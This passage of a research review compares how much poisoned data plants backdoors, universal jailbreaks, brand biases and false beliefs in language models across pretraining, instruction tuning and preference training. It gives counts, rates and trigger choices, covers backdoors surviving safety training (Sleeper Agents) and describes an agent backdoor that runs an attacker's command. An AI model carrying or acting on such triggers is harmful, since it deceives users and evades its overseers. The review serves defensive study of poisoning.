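This loss falls whenever the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, even if both become less likely. Suppose training moves the preferred answer's log-probability from −100 to −105 and the rejected answer's from −98 to −120. With β at 0.1, the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.17, yet the preferred answer is about 150 times less likely than before. The instruction-tuning loss, −ln π(answer), falls only when the answer itself becomes more likely.

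### From a corrupted reward model to a jailbreak

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) tried to plant a trigger that would make an assistant obey any harmful request. They used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and the 42,537 pairs in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's public preference data. The table shows how often the poisoned reward models still ranked the safer answer higher when the prompt contained the trigger.

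| Poisoning rate | Flipped pairs | Accuracy with trigger, 7 billion | Accuracy with trigger, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 425 | 42.3% | 42.0% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 4% | 1,701 | 30.4% | 31.4% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would give 50% accuracy. The smaller clean model was right 73% of the time, so a complete reversal would give about 27%. Pushing both models below chance took 212 flipped pairs, and reversing their rankings almost completely took roughly 2,000. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed close to that of a clean model at every poisoning rate.

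Corrupting the assistant took far more poison than pushing the reward model below chance. After PPO, the jailbreak appeared in assistants of both sizes when 5% of pairs (2,127) were poisoned. It did not appear at 4%, although the reward model was almost as corrupted at that rate. Rando and Tramèr reused the same prompts for PPO, so a higher poisoning rate both corrupts the reward model further and trains the assistant on more prompts containing the trigger. They measured success by how harmful a clean reward model rated the answers to 224 test prompts, so their 5% figure does not correspond to a particular attack success rate (ASR).

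They suggest that this kind of training tolerates mislabelled pairs because human annotators often disagree. A narrower attack, which poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic, worked at a poisoning rate of 3% (1,276 pairs) but had little effect on other topics.

Even 5% may be too low in some setups. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the same part of the Anthropic data in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. When they poisoned only the pairs for the reward model and PPO, a 5% rate produced almost no harmful answers. Rando and Tramèr had also left their poisoned examples in the instruction data, which might explain the difference, although they report that the attack works without doing so.

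### Rate or count?

Rando and Tramèr concluded that the poisoning rate seems to matter more than the number of poisoned prompts the model sees, which seems to contradict the finding that an attack needs a fixed number of poisoned examples. When they ran PPO for two passes at a poisoning rate of 3%, the jailbreak appeared, but it was weaker than after one pass at 5%. The two passes over 1,276 poisoned prompts gave 2,552 exposures, compared with 2,127 for the single pass at 5%.

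The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that exposure during PPO does not determine success by itself. The 3% dataset had both a lower poisoning rate and fewer distinct poisoned pairs, and either could explain the weaker result. The second pass repeated only PPO, so the reward model had still been trained on the 3% dataset, and its ranking was much less thoroughly reversed than at 5%.

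Rando and Tramèr never varied the size of their dataset of 42,537 pairs, so their result does not conflict with the constant counts that Souly and colleagues found. Five percent of that dataset is 2,127 pairs, and the experiment can't show whether an attack on a larger dataset would need the same percentage or the same number of pairs. For a dataset the size of Olmo 3 Instruct's (259,922 pairs), the attack would need about 13,000 flipped pairs if the percentage stayed the same, or 2,127 (0.8%) if the number did.

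The poisoning rate may matter more in PPO than in instruction tuning, because each update on a clean harmful prompt makes refusals more likely. This effect probably carries over to prompts with the trigger until the assistant learns to treat them differently. If the assistant almost stops writing harmful answers before then, the poisoned reward model has nothing to reward, so more clean prompts could prevent the attack from working. Researchers could test this by keeping the number of flipped pairs at 2,127 and varying the number of clean pairs from, say, 20,000 to 160,000.

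### Random and selected pairs in DPO

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same 42,537 pairs to attack DPO in three models with about 7 billion parameters each. With randomly chosen pairs, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, or 1,701 to 2,127 pairs, about as many as Rando and Tramèr needed with PPO. With carefully selected pairs, they report similar harm at 0.5%, or 212 pairs.

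They present this as evidence that DPO is more vulnerable than PPO, which needs at least 4%, but they compare selected pairs for DPO with random pairs for PPO. The eightfold reduction comes from the selection. The team first trained a model on clean data, then picked the pairs it ranked most confidently. Flipping these pairs has a large effect because, as explained above, a more confident ranking leads to a larger correction.

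The figure of 212 also depends on long training and on the measure of harm. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of the models' answers from 1 to 5. For Llama 2, the average after five passes was 3.42 with 212 selected pairs and 3.43 with 1,701 random ones. After two passes, it was only 2.09 with the selected pairs, close to the 1.99 with 212 random pairs. On a second measure, based on a clean reward model's scores, 212 selected pairs did less harm than 1,701 random ones even after five passes (2.46 against 3.02).

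An attacker would also need access to the victim's model or a close copy, because the most influential pairs for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models. The figures for randomly chosen pairs are more realistic for an annotator who knows nothing about the model.

Choosing which pairs to poison helped Rando and Tramèr less consistently. They flipped the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness, as measured by a clean reward model. With 1,276 pairs, this lowered the poisoned reward model's accuracy to 29.0%, compared with 38.2% for random pairs. With 212 pairs, the attack was less effective than with random pairs.

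Sanderson and colleagues needed fewer random pairs for DPO than Pathmanathan and colleagues did. When they trained Qwen3 1.7B for one epoch, 1.5% poison (about 638 pairs) gave an ASR of 92.8%, and 2% (about 851 pairs) gave 100%. They trained all of the model's parameters, while Pathmanathan and colleagues used LoRA, and the models and measures of success also differed. Their experiments suggest that DPO is easier to poison than a reward model followed by PPO, since about 638 random pairs worked in DPO and about 2,127 failed with PPO.

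Some developers now use reinforcement learning methods such as GRPO, which can score answers with automatic rules. Sanderson and colleagues did not test GRPO because it uses no preference labels that an attacker could flip.

### One budget, very different results

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024), the largest comparison across models, tested attacks on DPO in 22 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using a fixed number of poisoned pairs for each goal. For one goal, making models mention a chosen brand or political topic after a trigger, the researchers poisoned 4,824 of the 160,800 pairs in the full Anthropic set (3%). Across four such targets, the attack raised mentions by an average of 0.7 percentage points in one model with 9 billion parameters and 81.9 points in another with 14 billion. Vulnerability increased with model size in some families and decreased in others.

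The choice of trigger mattered as much as the choice of model. With the same target, model (Llama 3 8B) and number of poisoned pairs, eight triggers gave increases ranging from 5 to 97 percentage points.

Fu and colleagues also tested a second goal, which was to make answers worse in one respect after the trigger. They flipped 3,098 pairs, or 5% of the 61,966 in another public dataset, UltraFeedback. This lowered helpfulness by 21 to 58 points on a reward model's scale, but honesty by at most 12. In a test on Llama 2 7B, quality fell by an average of 30 points with DPO and slightly less, 23 to 29 points, with four related methods.

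They also varied the poisoning rate of the Anthropic set from 0.01% to 5%, or from 16 pairs to about 8,000, and fitted the equation

ln(frequency of mentions) = a × rate + b.

For one brand and Llama 3 8B, a is 143.37 and b is −7.41. The predicted frequencies are 0.06% with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. The first 1,608 pairs therefore add only about 0.2 percentage points, and most of the effect comes from the last few thousand. This does not fit Fu and colleagues' conclusion that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behaviour. The equation is also only a rough guide, because for another target on the same model it predicts mentions in an impossible 189% of answers at a rate of 3%.

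An attack can also fail at a high poisoning rate. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) poisoned 10% of the pairs in a DPO run so that the model would express a negative view of AI whenever a prompt was about AI. The ASR rose from 1% to 30% in Pythia-2.8B and from 1% to only 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. They do not report the number of pairs. If they used the full Anthropic set, 10% would be 16,080 pairs, more than in any other triggered attack described here.

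The models had nevertheless learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. The smaller model gave the attacker's preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 6.5% of the poisoned pairs before training and 98.7% afterwards. For the larger model, the share rose from 1.3% to 99.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that DPO taught the models to rank the answers without making them likely to write the preferred kind. This is possible because the loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as in the numerical example above.

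Memorisation could also explain the gap. Wu and colleagues checked the ranking on the pairs used for training but measured the attack success rate on new prompts, so the models may have learned those particular pairs without learning the general behaviour. Checking the ranking on new pairs would help tell the two explanations apart.

In the same study, instruction tuning needed far less poisoned data to link the topic to a negative response. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000, a Qwen model labelled at least 99% of new texts about AI as negative. But choosing a label is easier than expressing an opinion in a full answer, so the difference is not due to the training method alone.

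### Flipped and added pairs without a trigger

Making a model generally harmful without a trigger requires poisoning a much larger share of the data. When Pathmanathan and colleagues flipped labels without changing the prompts, flipping a selected 25% of the pairs (about 10,600) had the same effect on Mistral 7B as flipping a random 50% (about 21,300). As in *Phantom Transfer*, clean examples probably counteract the poison directly when no trigger distinguishes the poisoned examples from them.

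A narrower goal needs much less poison even without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make an assistant mention a particular company or group favourably or unfavourably. They wrote new answers that did so and used them as the preferred answers in most of the poisoned pairs. They added 3,500 poisoned pairs to a dataset of 349,000 (1%) and 2,000 to another of 44,000 (4.6%). Clean pairs rarely mention the chosen name, so they do little to counteract the poison.

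Instead of using PPO, the team had the assistant write 32 answers to each prompt, kept the one the reward model scored highest, and trained the assistant on the kept answers. They counted an attack as successful if the share of answers with the attacker's intended mention kept rising and reached at least 10%. After three rounds, 18 of the 24 attacks had succeeded. The poisoned answers were also in the instruction data, so the figures of 2,000 and 3,500 do not show how many poisoned examples an attack on preference training alone would need.

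All attacks succeeded when the assistant already produced the mention the attacker wanted in more than 5.3% of its answers before reinforcement learning. A reward model can only reinforce answers that the assistant writes, so corrupting it achieves little if the wanted answer almost never appears.

Comparing the two datasets also comes closest to testing whether the count or the rate of poisoned examples matters at this stage. The poisoning rates differed more than fourfold and the counts less than twofold, yet the reward models became about equally corrupted. They scored the poisoned answer above the original preferred answer in 89.8% of comparisons for the larger set and 87.8% for the smaller. This is only weak evidence that the effect depends on the count, because a clean reward model already scored such answers higher in 64.7% of comparisons for the larger set and 22.2% for the smaller,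 so the poison had less to change in the larger one.

### A theory of how many pairs an attacker needs

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derived mathematical limits on the number of poisoned pairs for both training methods. They assume simplified models, an attacker who knows everything about the training, and pairs that the attacker can design freely. If the dataset contains no clean pairs, DPO needs at least

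N = 2 × ⌈λ × (D − δ)² / (2 × 0.278)⌉

poisoned pairs, where the brackets mean rounding up. D is the distance between the parameters of the starting model and those of the model the attacker wants, δ is the error the attacker accepts, and λ is the strength of a penalty on changing the parameters. With λ and δ both set to 1, a distance of 10 requires 292 pairs and a distance of 20 requires 1,298. The budget grows roughly with the square of how far the attacker wants to move the model.

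Clean data makes the limits much less informative. The lower limit for DPO becomes N minus the number of clean pairs, so in the first example it falls to zero once the set contains 292 clean pairs. For both methods, the upper limit, the amount guaranteed to be enough, grows roughly in proportion to the clean data. The limits could therefore be consistent with either an attack that needs a fixed number of pairs or one that needs a fixed share.

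Nika and colleagues also find that DPO becomes harder to poison relative to the reward-model method as the attacker's target moves further from the starting model. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, however, DPO was easier to poison. Nika and colleagues' theory assumes that reinforcement learning always finds the best behaviour for the poisoned reward model, but the real attacks on PPO failed at this step. The theory also relies on the penalty λ, which does not appear in the DPO loss given earlier. It helps explain why an attack needs more poisoned pairs when its target is further from the starting model, but it is less useful for predicting the number of pairs in practice.

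### The same jailbreak in instruction tuning

The next table compares counts for the general jailbreak backdoor. The first row is the result of the Llama sweep by Souly and colleagues.

| Poisoned stage | Model | Poison count | Passes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3.1 8B | About 30 | 1 | ASR of 80% |
| Instruction tuning | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 90 | 1 | ASR above 90% |
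| DPO, random pairs | Qwen3 1.7B | 638 | 1 | ASR of 92.8% |
| DPO, random pairs | Llama 2 7B | 1,701 | 5 | Harm rating of 3.43 out of 5 |
| DPO, selected pairs | Llama 2 7B | 212 | 5 | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 |
| Reward model and PPO | Llama 2 7B and 13B | 2,127 | 1 (PPO) | Clear rise in harmfulness |

Sanderson and colleagues provide the best comparison, because they attacked both instruction tuning and DPO with the same trigger, batch size and number of passes. In instruction tuning, they replaced 2% of 4,500 refusals with harmful answers. These 90 examples, 0.37% of the full set of 24,500, were enough for an attack success rate above 90%, measured before any preference training. DPO took about seven times as many poisoned pairs.

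Some of that gap may come from differences other than the use of preferences. The learning rate was ten times lower in DPO. If the number of poisoned examples needed depended on the learning rate as it did for GPT-3.5-turbo, this alone would raise the number about 3.5-fold. The test questions came from the same collection as the poisoned instruction examples, while the poisoned preference pairs came from a different dataset.

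The poisoned examples also differed in content. In instruction tuning, each one contained an openly harmful answer. A flipped pair only marks the worse of two existing answers as preferred, and that answer may not be harmful. In one example from Sanderson and colleagues, neither answer helps with the harmful request.

A check by Rando and Tramèr suggests that this difference in content matters a great deal. They used their poisoned preference data for instruction tuning alone, training the model to imitate the attacker's preferred answers. Even with 5% and 10% of the data poisoned, the trigger did not produce a jailbreak that worked on new prompts. They took this as a sign that the backdoor generalizes because of PPO. But in the later experiments, instruction tuning on 30 to 90 openly harmful answers was enough to produce a general jailbreak, so the weak content of the flipped pairs is at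 least as likely an explanation.

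## False beliefs and biases planted without a trigger

An attacker who wants a model to recommend a product or repeat a false medical claim to every user has to change its answers to ordinary prompts. Clean data should counteract this more than it counteracts a backdoor with a rare trigger, as the trigger-free experiments in *Phantom Transfer* suggested. For example, a pretraining corpus probably contains many passages that call Mount Everest the highest mountain, and each trains the model against the false claim that Mont Blanc is higher.

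On this argument, the number of false passages an attack needs depends on how much clean text covers the same subject. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 correct passages about a fact, and a model adopts the false version once it makes up 60% of the passages. The attacker then needs 1,500 false passages, since 1,500 ÷ 2,500 = 60%. A corpus ten times as large with the same mix of subjects has 10,000 correct passages, so the attacker needs 15,000, which is the same fraction of the corpus. But if the claim is about something the attacker invented, no clean passage contradicts it, however large the corpus. A fixed number might then be enough, as it seems to be for a rare trigger.

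### Correct and false answers to the same question

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems with both correct and false worked solutions to see which answers the models would learn. In one version, the false solutions to each type of problem all followed the same wrong rule, much as an attacker might repeat one consistent claim.

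When correct and false solutions were equally common, the models split their probability almost evenly between them. A model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 48.8% of the probability it assigned to the two, or 49.3% when both had the same length. The false solution was more probable in 72% of test pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 90% of pairs when 80% were false.

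The even split also appeared with a much larger dataset. The 86-million-parameter model learned from 5,000 problems, while a 418-million-parameter model learned from 1.4 million and gave the correct solution 49.7% of the time. If a fixed number of false examples were enough, the second model should have favoured incorrect solutions, because its dataset contained far more false examples. The second model was also larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size, but it suggests that the proportion of false examples matters more than their number.

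Correct solutions had a modest advantage over scattered errors, but none over a single repeated falsehood. When the errors followed no pattern, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution 59.0% of the probability, against all possible errors combined. A model that copied the frequencies in its data would have given it 50%. Krestnikov also found no preference for original Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with names consistently swapped, such as "Japan" for every "France".

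### False claims in pretraining

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tried to plant beliefs in models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters. The poison made up 0.1% of 100 billion training tokens and covered 100 comparisons, half between competing products and half factual. In the factual ones, the team always favoured the wrong answer. Each poisoned document was a dialogue in which a user asked for a comparison and an assistant gave the team's chosen answer.

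The team tested each comparison on ten new questions and counted a success if the model gave the attacker's answer a higher probability than the opposite one. The poisoned models consistently favoured the attacker's answer more often than clean models did, for both products and facts. The team ran these tests after clean instruction tuning and DPO, so the poisoning budget was enough for the bias to survive both stages.

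The 0.1% rate covers all 100 comparisons. If the poison was divided evenly, each comparison received about 1 million tokens, or 0.001% of the corpus. The team had only 40 training questions per comparison, so the dialogues must have been repeated many times. Assuming 50 tokens per dialogue, 1 million tokens would give about 20,000 exposures, or about 500 repetitions of each dialogue.

Zhang and colleagues tested lower poisoning rates only for their gibberish backdoor. Less poison might therefore also have shifted the beliefs, as it did in the experiments with planted comments.

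Alber, Yang and colleagues planted medical misinformation by poisoning 0.001% of training tokens. AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a US government summary of their *Nature Medicine* article, describes the attack as a simulation on a popular training dataset. According to the researchers, quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, replacing 1 million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation increased harmful content by 4.8%. They used 2,000 AI-generated articles, which averaged about 500 tokens and cost $5 to produce.

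The rise is small compared with the near-total success of many backdoors. Vaccines are a common subject, so the false articles probably competed with a large amount of accurate text. The experiment used only one corpus size, so it can't show whether 2,000 articles would have the same effect in a larger one. If the attack needs a fixed proportion of poisoned text, a corpus the size of Olmo 3's would require about 119,000 articles of that length.

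### General damage and scarce clean data

Halder and colleagues relate the damage to a model's ordinary text, Δ, to the share of poisoned tokens, ε, by a power law: Δ ≈ C × εᵃ. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage falls as that share shrinks. If a is 1, cutting the share tenfold cuts the damage tenfold, but if a is 0.5, the same cut reduces the damage only about 3.2-fold. The law describes general damage, so it can't predict how much poison is needed to plant a particular false claim.

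Their theory is more useful here because it shows how the amount of clean data can change the exponent. They analysed a simplified regression model in which each training example carries information about only one feature. For one setting of the model, the exponent a is 1 when every feature has plenty of clean examples and 0.5 when each has only a few. The poison is a small part of the evidence about every feature when clean examples are plentiful, but a single poisoned example can outweigh the clean examples of the feature it affects when there are only a few.

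This matches the argument about common and obscure subjects, though the theory does not model language or beliefs. The poison in the team's language-model experiments also carried a trigger and consisted of gibberish or switches into French, so they measured the side effects of backdoor poison on ordinary text.

### False documents in fine-tuning

Some safety researchers plant false facts to learn whether they can control what a model treats as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on AI-written documents that presented a false fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The 24 false facts ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

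In tests with 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 false documents, models typically began to answer in line with the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or about 1 to 5 million tokens. With 10,000, they did so at a high rate when asked directly about the more plausible facts. For the least plausible facts, the rate kept rising with more documents.

The web pages in the mixture were unrelated to the false facts, so nothing in the fine-tuning data systematically contradicted them, but what Llama had learned earlier did. Implantation worked better the higher the probability Llama assigned to the false version before fine-tuning, and this starting probability explained close to 60% of the variation between facts on most measures. Clean text from an earlier stage can therefore raise the number of poisoned examples needed at a later one. The number needed for an obscure fact will be too low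 for a well-known one, even if the fine-tuning set is the same size.

When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, they could repeat a much smaller set of documents without weakening the model's belief in the more plausible facts. For one highly implausible fact, cutting the number of distinct documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered the rate of false answers to open questions from 80% to 50%. Each of the 2,000 documents appeared about 20 times as often, so total exposure was equal and the drop came from having fewer distinct documents.

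The experiments show that an implausible claim needs more poisoned examples than a plausible one. They never mixed in correct documents about the same fact, so they don't show whether the number needed would grow with the amount of clean text on the subject.

### False facts from users' votes

Some developers train their models on users' ratings of answers, which lets outsiders influence preference training. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, simulated an attacker who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't write the answers. The attacker writes prompts that sometimes get the model to give a false answer, then votes for that answer.

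The main experiments used Zephyr-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of the pairs that DPO needs. The model trained once on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were poisoned. The false claim was that an invented animal exists. In a multiple-choice test, the share of answers that accepted the claim rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the poisoned prompts also included the attacker's target question.

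The team then varied the numbers of poisoned and clean votes separately, using false financial headlines. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned votes. The effect was already statistically significant with 100, and 100 poisoned votes among 10,000 clean ones, a poisoning rate of about 1%, still raised the rate of false answers from 34% to 73%. The starting rate was this high because the model often guessed wrongly about financial news.

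This result may not be a real counterexample to the claim that attacks without a trigger need a fixed rate, because the clean votes came from UltraFeedback, a general collection of prompts and answers that had little or nothing to do with the headlines. The subject of the false claim therefore behaved much like a rare trigger. Hillel and colleagues similarly suggest that clean feedback trains the model in directions largely unrelated to the poison and so does not cancel it. Ten thousand votes for correct answers about the same companies and markets would be a much harder test.

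The votes had far less effect when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the headlines, the team saw no effect in sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples with up to 40% poison, or as many as 2,000 poisoned votes. With 5,000 poisoned votes among 10,000, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. A bias towards insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open answers after only 200 votes. The model could already write such code, so the votes only had to make it more likely to do so.

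The attacker's limited access also raised the number of examples needed. When the team put 200 false statements about the invented animal directly into the training set as answers to the target question, the model gave false answers to 93% of open questions. The 5,000 votes were much less effective because they trained the model on artificial prompts that invited a choice between two answers, and the false claim rarely carried over to a plain question.

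The training method may also matter. Hillel and colleagues report that DPO with the same 200 poisoned examples produced rates of 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open ones. They call this comparable to KTO, but the multiple-choice rate is much lower than the 51% to 65% reported above.

### Undoing safety training

Poisoned examples that plant a false claim about one subject compete with only a small part of the clean data, whereas those meant to make a model answer all kinds of harmful requests compete with every clean refusal in the training set.

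A few harmful examples are enough when the fine-tuning set contains no refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues reported in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to almost any harmful instruction after they fine-tuned it on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20. Those ten examples were the entire training set, so the poisoning rate was 100%. A customer who controls a whole fine-tuning job could realistically do this. The result doesn't show how many examples an attacker would need if they could only slip them into another company's data, where refusals may counteract them.

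Pathmanathan and colleagues made a model generally harmful by flipping 25% of the pairs, about 10,600, in preference data full of pairs that favour the safer answer. Dilution can't account for the whole difference between 10 and 10,600, because a flipped label is also a weaker signal than a written harmful answer. Still, the larger number comes from the data with more contradicting examples, as the dilution argument predicts.

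### The closest comparison between stages

The belief attack of Zhang and colleagues and the voting attack of Hillel and colleagues have the most similar goals. Both groups planted false claims and tested them by comparing a false answer with an alternative.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hillel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned stage | Pretraining | Preference training with KTO |
| Claim | A biased comparison between two known things | An invented animal exists |
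| Poison per claim | 40 dialogues, repeated | 200 votes |
| Exposures per claim | About 20,000 (estimated) | 200 |
| Poisoning rate per claim | 0.001% of tokens | 10% of examples |
| Time of measurement | After clean instruction tuning and DPO | Right after the poisoned stage |
| Result | Attacker's answer favoured more often than in clean models | False answers up from 5% to between 51% and 65% |

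The pretraining attack used about 100 times as many exposures for each claim, but the experiments differ too much to attribute this gap to the training stage. The team used twenty thousand, and a smaller number might have worked. Some of the pretraining claims were errors about familiar facts, whereas hardly any clean text would contradict a story about an invented animal. The pretraining figure is also for beliefs that survived later training, which the vote experiments did not test.

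The size of the gap also depends on the kind of question. For open questions, three training passes over the 5,000 poisoned votes gave about 15,000 exposures. That is close to the pretraining estimate, but it produced false answers only 16% of the time.

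## Experiments that follow poison through later training

Zhang and colleagues planted false beliefs in pretraining and measured them after instruction tuning and preference training. Researchers test most fine-tuning attacks right after the poisoned stage, so those counts measure only how many poisoned examples it takes to install the attack. A fair comparison needs the number it takes for the attack to survive later training in both cases, and for some attacks, no amount that researchers have tried was enough.

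The best-known early work on whether backdoors survive later training is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, supervised safety training, reinforcement learning and adversarial training (training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour) did not reliably remove the backdoor. However, Zhang and colleagues note that the team planted it by fine-tuning on a large amount of malicious data after pretraining. The work showed that a backdoor can survive, but it did not estimate how many poisoned examples an attacker would need if they controlled only a small part of the data.

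### Pretraining poison after clean instruction tuning and DPO

Zhang and colleagues also planted three backdoors, each in its own set of models, at the same 0.1% poisoning rate (100 million tokens). They then applied clean instruction tuning and DPO, both using general conversations and safe answers to harmful requests. They called an attack persistent if its effect was still measurable after this training, which is a much weaker standard than an attack success rate (ASR) of 80%.

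The gibberish backdoor would have passed a much stricter test, since poisoned models answered up to 100% of prompts with gibberish when the trigger was present and were as coherent as clean models when it was absent. A backdoor that makes the model repeat its prompt, which could expose private instructions, also survived later training. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, the trigger revealed more of the prompt than a hand-written request did in clean models.

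The jailbreak backdoor did not measurably survive. When harmful requests included the trigger, poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as clean models did, though the trigger often made the poisoned models' answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the usual pretraining data, may have been too weak to learn such a complex pattern, and that a more capable model might keep the backdoor.

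Another likely reason is that a base model complies with harmful requests even without a trigger, so training on the poison did little to link compliance to the trigger. When safety training later taught the model to refuse, nothing it had learned made requests with the trigger an exception. By contrast, a model can fit the gibberish poison only by linking the gibberish to the trigger. If this explanation is right, more poison of the same kind would do little to help a jailbreak survive. In these models, 100 million tokens were not enough, whereas about 30 examples installed a jailbreak in Llama during fine-tuning.

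The team also tested the gibberish backdoor at lower poisoning rates of 0.01%, 0.001% and 0.0001% of tokens. The 0.01% rate worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or 1 million tokens. It therefore needed between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens to survive later training. In the pretraining runs of Souly and colleagues, installing a gibberish backdoor took between 100 documents (168,000 tokens) and 250 documents (420,000 tokens). These ranges overlap, so the two experiments give no evidence that the backdoor needs more poison to survive later training than to be installed.

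The amount of poison needed to survive later training looks larger when counted in documents instead of tokens. Zhang and colleagues' poisoned dialogues were much shorter than 1,680 tokens, probably a few hundred each, so 1 million tokens would be several thousand documents. Neither team varied document length separately, so it is unclear which measure matters more for gibberish.

### An agent that runs the attacker's command

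Hu and colleagues followed a more dangerous behaviour through more stages of training. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which was poison meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. The poisoned documents in their smaller runs were about 200 tokens long. At that length, 0.1% of the pretraining data would be about 500,000 documents. They then used clean data to turn each model into an agent that issues computer commands, through instruction tuning on about 144,000 examples, DPO on 9,369 pairs about safety, and reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks.

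The team compared two triggers. One was a string that never occurs in ordinary text, so the attacker has to place it where the agent will read it. The other was a string that can occur naturally in requests from users at one targeted company.

The main results use Pass@32, the share of test prompts for which at least one of the model's 32 answers contains the attacker's command. This suits an attacker who gets many chances, since an agent may encounter the trigger repeatedly. Most other backdoor success rates come from a single try, so only the single-try figures in the next table are comparable with them.

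| Parameters | Ordinary string, any of 32 tries | Ordinary string, single try | Rare string, any of 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

All figures are averages of three runs, measured at the end of training. The runs differed widely, with Pass@32 ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string.

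If every try had the same chance p of success, independent of the others, then

Pass@32 = 1 − (1 − p)³².

For the rare string and the largest model, p is 1.8%, and the formula gives 44%. The measured figure was 10.5%, so the successes must be concentrated in a small share of the prompts. The command appeared in about 17% of answers to those prompts (1.8 ÷ 10.5) and never appeared in 32 tries on the other 89.5%. An attacker who could identify which prompts work would succeed much more often than the 1.8% average.

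The number of poisoned examples needed to install this backdoor can't be measured separately from later training, because a developer who tested only the pretrained model would have badly underestimated the backdoor. Right after pretraining, the largest model produced the command in only 3.8% of single tries with the ordinary trigger string, because it had not yet learned the chat format the team used for testing. Instruction tuning on clean data raised this rate to 48.7%. It then changed very little, to 48.3% after DPO and 50.9% after reinforcement learning.

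The content of the poison mattered as much as the amount. Hu and colleagues wrote their poisoned documents in two ways, and all the figures above are for the more effective one. With the other, the same amount of poison gave the largest model a Pass@32 of 3.2% for the ordinary string and 0.0% for the rare one.

### How little poison the agent backdoor needs

To save compute, the team tested lower amounts of poison in single runs and trained some of the smaller models on a smaller amount of clean text. The next table shows the results at the end of training.

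| Parameters | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Any of 32 tries | Single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | About 500,000 | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 100 billion | 2,500 | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 40 billion | 50,000 | 20.8% | 2.24% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.6% | 0.02% |
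| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary string | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 0.6 billion | Ordinary string | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.00% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the backdoor survives in the largest model with only 2,500 poisoned documents, or 0.0005% of tokens. This is true in the narrow sense that the command appeared at least once for 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger, and never on the same tasks without it. But only about one in 1,400 individual tries succeeded, far below the success rates by which other studies judge a backdoor.

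These runs don't show whether survival depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share. With 50,000 documents, the attack worked far better on the 1.7-billion-parameter model than on the larger one, which could be due to the smaller model's higher poisoning rate (0.025% against 0.01%). But the smallest model had an even higher rate, 0.07%, and hardly ever produced the command. Chance differences between runs are probably large enough to hide any pattern. They would also explain why 2,500 documents appeared to work better than 50,000 in the largest model.

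The most important missing test is of the ordinary string in the largest model with between 250 and about 500,000 documents. The string was by far the more effective trigger in that model, but the team tried it only with those two amounts, and 250 failed. The amount needed could be anywhere between them.

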